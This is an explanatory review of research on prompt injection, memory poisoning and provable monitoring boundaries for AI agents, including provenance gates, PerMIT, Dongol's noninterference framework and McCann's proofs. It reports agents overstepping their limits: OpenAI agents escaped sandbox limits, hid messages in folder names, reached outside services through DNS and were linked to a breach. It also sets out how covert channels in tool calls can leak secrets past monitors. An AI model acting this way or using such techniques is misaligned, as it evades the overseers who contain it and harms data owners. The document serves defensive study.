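One example uses OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health check" that includes a web address, and the agent saves a summary in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and it creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's web address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this restriction doesn't block the attack because the owner asked for the job.

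A warning in the context did not prevent this. Maloyan and Namiot gave one unnamed model the stored note, OpenClaw's own security warning and the owner's request. The model requested a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version.

Their remedy is a provenance gate outside the model. The gate records the sources of everything the agent reads or stores, and a combined item keeps all its sources, as with Costa and colleagues' integrity labels. Before a consequential action α, the gate gathers the sources of everything that has been in the model's context during the session into one set, Π(α). In simplified form, its rule is:

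Allow α only if Π(α) ⊆ trusted sources, or the owner has approved α

The attacker's email remains listed as a source of the summary for as long as the summary stays in memory, so the gate blocks the scheduled job. The owner can approve the job from a separate device that the model cannot control. The approval covers only that exact action, works once and expires if unused.

The rule is as strict as Costa and colleagues' cautious labels, since after one outside invoice the bookkeeper would have to approve every later payment in that session. Approval also depends on what she notices, and an attacker's web address may look much like any other.

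Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate enforces its rule under seven assumptions, one of which is that every relevant read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints. They have built five of the ten and written 42 software tests. They have not yet measured how many attacks the gate stops in use or how much legitimate work it blocks.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, instead hide untrusted memories from the agent. They split the work between a protected model and a quarantined one, as CaMeL does. The protected model uses memory through seven operations:

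- `write` and `evict` add and remove entries.
- `recall` returns trusted text in readable form. For untrusted text, it returns only a handle, a label that reveals nothing about the contents.
- `fill` searches untrusted memory for a value and returns a handle.
- `crystallize` produces a summary in a fixed form, which remains untrusted.
- `display` and `confirm` serve a confirmation gate, where a person or another model decides whether to trust a value.

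In the health-check example, the protected model would receive a handle for the web address. Before the scheduling tool could use the address, the gate would show it in full, along with its source and the owner's original instruction.

Jiang and colleagues prove that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that someone has confirmed for that tool. They also prove that the agent behaves identically in two runs, whatever its untrusted memories contain, if the runs have the same starting point, user inputs, random choices and schedule, and the gate displays and records the same things in both. Lean has checked both proofs for a single user, but the proof files are available only on request.

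In tests of PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an instruction in one session and triggers it in another, no attack succeeded when the model itself or a lightweight model operated the gate. The theorems do not cover this result. They assume that whatever passes the gate deserves trust, so both would still hold if a verifier approved the attacker's address.

A confirmation in PerMIT also stays valid for later calls. It is tied to one tool and an exact value, but not to the task or the other arguments. If the bookkeeper confirms an amount of £480 for one supplier, the assistant can later pay £480 to another confirmed supplier without asking about the amount again. Maloyan and Namiot's single-use approvals prevent this but produce more prompts.

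PerMIT can also share memories between users. Once enough people have confirmed an entry for a tool, others can use it without confirming it themselves. In tests with communities of up to 90 agents, none of the instructions the researchers directly injected reached this status. The protection depends on how many identities an attacker controls, since each one can add a confirmation.

### Permitted messages can carry secrets

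Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing its user's data to anyone else. He considered a service that processes a customer's private data and then produces a legitimate bill. The service's owner could hide some of the data in the amount charged. The service could also signal by locking and unlocking a file in a pattern that another program watches, or by varying how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson used "covert" for channels that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine.

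A tool call with a closed list of values can leak in the same way as the bill. The limit of log₂ m bits on a fixed-choice answer in FIDES applies to each call, so n calls with a free choice among m values can carry at most n × log₂ m bits. For 100 calls with 16 values each, the bound is

100 × log₂ 16 = 100 × 4 = 400 bits

That is 50 bytes, enough for a long password or fifteen eight-digit account numbers. The real leak may be much smaller, because the recipient has to see the values and know the code, and the task may dictate many of the choices. But the bound rises to about 409 bits if the agent can also skip any of the 100 calls, because it then has 17 options each time. Timing could add more.

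A number can carry much more information than a choice from a short list. A payment of up to £500 can take 50,000 values in whole pence, so its amount can carry about 15.6 bits. Two payments could therefore leak an eight-digit account number to a dishonest supplier on the approved list without breaking the £500 or £2,000 limits.

Narrower types reduce the leak. With 4 possible values per call instead of 16, the 100 calls can carry only 200 bits. A rate limit slows the leak, but capping the total requires a limit on the total number of calls. Ten calls a day with 4 possible values each can carry 20 bits a day, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in 13 days.

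The firm can also remove a choice. If the harness copies each amount from a trusted invoice record, the assistant can no longer hide anything in the amounts. It might still choose the order of the payments, unless the harness sorts them. Ten payments have 3,628,800 possible orders, which can carry almost 22 bits. Removing every choice would stop these leaks but leave the assistant with nothing to decide.

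OpenAI's agents used a permitted service to exchange messages in this way. METR reports that they needed only the permissions for installing packages, because the service did not separate different users' activity. OpenAI's rebuild of the service in early July wiped an earlier message board. On 8 July, agents created another by putting messages in folder names, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours.

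### Do boundaries still help?

GitLab replies that existing controls still work, because agents can use only the privileges they obtain and the systems they can contact. The July incident partly supports this. OpenAI's block on direct connections left the agents with few ways out, and they had to find previously unknown flaws in the package service to get out through it. Permissions at Hugging Face also stopped one GPT-5.6 agent from reading further after it had broken into a worker.

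A small attack surface is also easier to repair, since OpenAI could remove the package service. But closing one route may leave others open. According to *Tracekit Box*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, which the network filter did not cover.

Boundaries can also expose an attack, because unusual traffic stands out when a service normally handles simple requests, but somebody still has to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the ExploitGym evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need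 to stop. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked its agents to it.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so it is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar attack.

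OpenAI also concludes that no single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several independent ones. The firm's bank, for example, could enforce the £2,000 daily limit separately from the harness. An attacker using the converter, the import file or a planted memory could then take no more than £2,000 a day from the account. Secrets are harder to protect with a limit like this, because an attacker may need only one leaked password.

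## What can be proved about such a boundary?

The firm's bank can enforce a £2,000 daily limit by adding up one day's payments, but no similar check can establish that the assistant has kept a password secret. Mathematical work on which rules a monitor can enforce explains why.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a single run of a program and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired by anything later in the run. For example, a £520 payment would violate the rule "No payment exceeds £500", so the monitor halts the assistant just before that payment goes out.

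"The firm eventually pays every genuine invoice" is a liveness property. However long the stationer has waited, the firm could still pay tomorrow, so a monitor can never detect a moment when the rule failed. Halting the assistant would only ensure that the stationer is never paid.

Some safety properties also can't be enforced by halting the assistant. The firm breaks the rule "pay within 30 days" at a definite moment, but halting the assistant doesn't keep the deadline from passing.

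Most mediating layers can refuse one call and let the agent continue, rather than only halting it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress actions and insert others. Suppose every payment must eventually have an entry in the firm's ledger, and the assistant usually pays first and writes the entry afterwards. When the payment request arrives, a monitor that can only halt must either let the payment through, though the entry may never follow, or stop a run that might have been fine. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the assistant writes the entry, then release both. This fails if the assistant needs the bank's confirmation number for the entry, because the payment and the entry then wait for each other.

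Secrecy is harder to guarantee because a leak may be visible only when two runs are compared. For example, an assistant could start its emails to the stationer with "Dear" when the firm's bank balance is above £10,000 and with "Hello" when it is lower. Each email would look innocent on its own. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the standard requirement, called noninterference, that any two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to the observer. A monitor has access only to the current run, so it cannot make this comparison, even if it can edit that run.

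The monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as "send no email after reading the balance". This rule is a safety property and keeps the balance out of the emails, but it also blocks harmless replies. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES apply the same idea more selectively.

### Does Rice's theorem rule out checking behaviour?

McCann bases the case for separating computation from effects on Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. The argument runs as follows:

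1. Treat a program as a function from its inputs to its outputs and a list of its effects.
2. Whether the program complies with a policy depends only on that function. Two programs that behave identically either both comply or both fail.
3. A useful policy permits some programs and forbids others.
4. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide such a property for every program.
5. A system should therefore check each structured request for an effect, because a program can decide whether a request has the required permission.

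The first four steps are sound, but they limit only what can be predicted from a program's code. A runtime monitor can wait for the actual request instead of predicting it, so the result does not support McCann's further claim that monitors cannot determine in general whether a program's next action will break the policy. For the same reason, the halting-problem proof by Shi, Du and colleagues does not rule out a mediating layer. McCann's own boundary waits for the request, as does any harness that checks tool calls, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer McCann's design to such a harness. The better reason is that McCann's design leaves ordinary code no way to produce an effect except through the boundary.

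The theorem also allows some programs to be checked in advance. TACIT's compiler accepts code only if it can establish that the code follows the rules, so it rejects some harmless code. Limiting the number of steps an agent can take also helps. McCann accepts that this makes compliance decidable in principle, but calls the number of cases intractable. McCann estimates M^(NK) cases for N tools with M argument values over K steps, which gives 10¹⁵ for three tools, ten values and five steps. If the agent calls one tool at each step, there are only (3 × 10)⁵ sequences, or 24.3 million. That is about twice the number of nodes that Agenra visited in its search to a bound of eight events.

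McCann makes a different argument against content filters, that nobody can formally define properties such as "harmful" for ordinary language. Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a filter, because a filter examines one output at a time. The argument about definitions is stronger, but it applies equally to structured requests, since a program cannot tell from a payment request whether the invoice behind it is genuine.

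### What McCann's machine-checked proofs cover

McCann's *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) presents proofs about this design, most of them checked by the proof assistant Rocq. The Rocq development has about 12,000 lines and leaves no step unproved. It contains 454 theorems, 30 of which McCann counts as core results. A companion paper, *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026), uses the same theorems to argue that the checks do not reduce what programs can compute.

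In the model, a program is a possibly endless tree of steps. It can return a value, compute silently or issue one of 14 kinds of directive. An interpreter runs four checks on each directive, performs the effect if all four succeed, and then carries out three recording steps. If a check fails, the program loops forever without performing any effect. The main theorem is that every program run through this interpreter satisfies a condition called `gov_safe`.

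That condition is weaker than McCann's description of it, that effects happen only under authorisation. The condition uses a flag that starts as false, and an effect is acceptable only when the flag is true. Any check sets the flag to true, whether the answer is yes or no, and the flag stays true after an effect. A program that ran one check, ignored the refusal and made a hundred payments would satisfy `gov_safe`. McCann's interpreter avoids this by repeating the checks for each directive, and a separate theorem proves that a refused directive has no effect. The protection comes from how the interpreter works, and the main theorem alone guarantees much less.

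The theorem also holds for any handler, the code that carries out a permitted directive. A handler that paid the stationer and then uploaded the supplier list would satisfy it, since both effects come after the checks. The tools therefore still need to be inspected.

Another theorem shows that programs in the system can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. McCann combines it with the main theorem to conclude that the system's capabilities and its rules match exactly. That conclusion goes too far, because a system that can compute anything may still lack the tools to produce a particular effect. For example, the firm could have a rule about refunds but no tool for issuing them.

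Two results have only paper proofs. One of them, also based on Rice's theorem, concludes that no computable function can replace the component that makes semantic judgements, which in practice is a language model. But McCann acknowledges that a language model is itself a computable function, and then reinterprets the result as showing that the rest of the system must treat the model as a black box, which is a different claim.

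To connect the model to the working system, McCann wrote a short reference program from the formal specification and compared its decisions with those of the real runtime. The tests covered seven properties with more than 10,000 random inputs each. The 188th input exposed a bug in the handling of permissions. After McCann fixed it, the two programs agreed every time. In addition, the part of the runtime that makes decisions is generated from the Rocq development.

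McCann likens this to the work on seL4, an operating-system kernel. The comparison is too generous, because seL4's developers proved that their C code matches its specification, whereas random tests only sample the possible inputs. The tests also compare decisions about directives, so they would not reveal an effect that never became a directive. McCann explicitly assumes that there are no such hidden effects. Elsewhere McCann calculates that a monitor covering 99 per cent of effect pathways has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one of 100 independent actions. The same calculation would apply to McCann's boundary if the runtime left 1 per cent of effects outside it.

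### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, has to reveal something about its user's calendar. Dongol therefore asks whether a prompt injection lets an attacker learn anything that the task would not have revealed anyway.

The framework covers agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted text. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan, the same monitor and the same starting memory, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs that satisfies this condition:

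leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂) = Sec(r₁) = σ₁ ∧ Sec(r₂) = σ₂ ∧ Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) ∧ Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

For a run r, Sec(r) is the list of secrets, Act(r) is what the attacker does and Obs(r) is what the attacker observes. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same thing but observes something different because the secrets differ. The agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent has a leak between the same two lists of secrets, even if the attacker has to use a different email to get it. If an injection makes the agent send the calendar, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because an honest meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar.

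The simplest monitor in the framework keeps a set C of the tools that the agent currently holds:

- It allows a call to tool t if t is in C.
- After a trusted input, it adds any tools that the input grants.
- After an untrusted read, it removes a fixed set of tools. Dongol calls this removal a fence.

In the main example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and is about to write the summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch an attacker's web address with the account number attached. If the agent can still use the fetching tool, two runs with different account numbers produce different web requests. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the leak comes from the injection and the agent is insecure. If a fence removes the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, the monitor refuses the call and the agent is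 secure.

Dongol proves a general version of this. If a fence removes every tool that an injection could call, and nothing restores those tools, the agent is relatively secure for every plan. The attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when, but the proof assumes that each injection is a single call, that the attacker observes only the contents and order of messages, and that the schedule on which the model obeys is fixed in advance. The theorem doesn't cover a model that reads a refusal and tries something else, as a real model may.

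The timing of the boundary matters. If the agent reads the email and then a secret before giving up its sending tool, an instruction injected through the email can make it send the secret while it still has the tool. Restoring the tool for the next task also causes a leak if the old email is still in the model's context.

### Verdicts on familiar defences

Dongol applies the same test to small models of several defences, including spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the language model will not follow instructions in it.

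| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | leaks | a worst-case model can ignore any marking |
| Two models, without labels on data | leaks | the model that reads the email can put private notes into its answer |
| Two models, with CaMeL-style labels | secure | the monitor refuses every reply based on private notes, including the honest one |
| The same labels, with a plan that branches on the answer | leaks | the choice between two public messages reveals the secret |
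| Approval of a tool | leaks | an injected message can use up the approval first |
| Approval of an exact call | secure, unless the attacker can observe timing | only the approved message can go out |
| Budget of one message | secure only if the planned message goes out before the agent reads the email | otherwise the injected message can go first |
| List of permitted web addresses | secure against the two attacks modelled | another attack reveals one bit by fetching a permitted page only for certain secrets |

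These verdicts apply to models of a few steps each, and Dongol warns against reading them as tests of the products. The CaMeL model leaves out a stricter mode that also labels data according to the branch that produced it. The spotlighting verdict follows from letting the attacker decide whether the language model obeys the marking, so it does not show how often a real language model would ignore it.

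A system can also count as "secure" while being useless or leaking a secret. A monitor that refuses everything passes the test, because the reference agent can do nothing either. Suppose the task is to tell an outsider whether a guessed four-digit number is the office door code. An honest answer reveals only whether that guess was right. If an injection makes the agent send the whole code, the system still passes, because for any two codes the outsider could have chosen a guess that distinguishes them. Dongol defines a stricter version of the test that rejects this case.

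The framework covers only leaks. It doesn't cover the forged invoice that sends the stationer's £180 to an attacker, because that attack reveals no secret. It also doesn't cover agents that choose each step as they go, including most coding agents, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

Dongol produced about 31,600 lines of proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL with the help of Claude Code. Isabelle checked every proof, so any mistake is more likely to lie in the definitions. The paper is a preprint by one author, and nobody has connected the model to a running agent. An operator would have to establish seven conditions, including complete mediation, refusals that the attacker cannot see, and fresh sessions that retain nothing from untrusted text. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory that breaks the last of these, because the planted instruction returns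 in each new session. Where Dongol finds a leak, the proof gives developers a test they can run, with two secrets, one malicious email and the difference to look for.

### What an outside observer cannot reconstruct

An operator might hope to avoid some of these problems by working out the agent's internal state from its visible actions. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this eventually becomes impossible. Suppose an observer records at most R bits per step. After t steps, there are at most 2^(Rt) different records. If the number of possible internal states is at least

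2^((R + δ)t), for some δ > 0,

there are more states than records, so at least two different states must produce the same record.

For example, a log that records which of eight channels was used at each step holds 3 bits per step, so there are about 1.07 billion possible logs after ten steps. If the internal state grows by 4 bits per step, there are about 1.1 trillion possible internal states by then, an average of 1,024 for each log.

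The argument depends on the growth assumption. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest that it holds when an agent keeps generating material and splitting its work into branches, and they accept that the problem may weaken if growth stops or observation keeps pace. A real machine has finite storage, so it can't satisfy the assumption forever, but the argument only needs states to outnumber records at one moment. That can happen because a few pages of stored notes can hold far more information than a short log of channels.

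Two states with the same log may differ only in the wording of a draft, so the result does not show that a dangerous state ever looks like a safe one. However, an assistant with a planted note in its memory could have the same log as one without it. The operator could still find the note by reading the memory, since the argument covers only inference from outside. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that operators should enforce rules on actions instead of trying to infer internal states. The argument supports not relying on the log to infer those states, but it does not show that rules on actions are enough.

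### How the proofs compare

The proofs about working boundaries all assume, in some form, that effects cannot bypass the mechanism being described. They differ more in how closely they match running code. Agenra has one of the closest links, because the functions in its proof also check live calls. Random comparison, which McCann and Khan both used, provides a weaker link but has found real bugs.

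| Source | What the proof establishes | Main assumptions | Link to running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | a monitor of one run that can only halt it enforces safety properties at most | the monitor has no other powers | none needed, since the limit applies to every such monitor |
| Harrison and colleagues | no algorithm can decide for every protection system whether a right can spread | commands can create new subjects or objects | none needed |
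| McCann | in a model of a workflow system, a check comes before any effect | no hidden effects; the runtime follows the model | more than 70,000 random comparisons; generated decision code |
| Dongol | in a model of an agent and monitor, a fence prevents injections from adding leaks | a fixed plan, single-call injections on a fixed schedule, seven deployment conditions | none, though each proof of a leak gives a test |
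| Romanchuk and Bondar | different internal states can produce the same outside record | internal states outgrow the possible records | none |
| Shivakumar and colleagues | a completed Agenra search finds exactly the states that its model can reach within k events | tools have no undeclared effects; the list of results is complete; calls come one at a time | the same Lean functions check live calls, but the surrounding Python is unverified |
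| Khan | SoundGate's decision rules keep its guarantees on approval, rejection, repetition and cancellation | every tool consults SoundGate; each key identifies one action | 12 million random operations without a difference |
| Zhang and Zhang | every protected effect falls within a ceiling that the user issued | complete mediation, an accurate view of the agent and four other premises | none reported |
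| Odersky and colleagues | the core type system tracks capabilities correctly | the agent's code stays within safe mode | the Scala compiler checks the code, but safe mode still lacks a proof |
| Garby and colleagues | in the LLMbda language, secrets cannot affect public outputs, and untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted outputs | the program does not override the rule; leaks through whether it finishes do not count | an interpreter for the language, with benchmark tests |
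| Jiang and colleagues | every argument to a sensitive tool came from the user or had a confirmation for that tool | whatever passes the confirmation gate deserves trust | benchmark tests of PerMIT, whose results the theorems do not cover |
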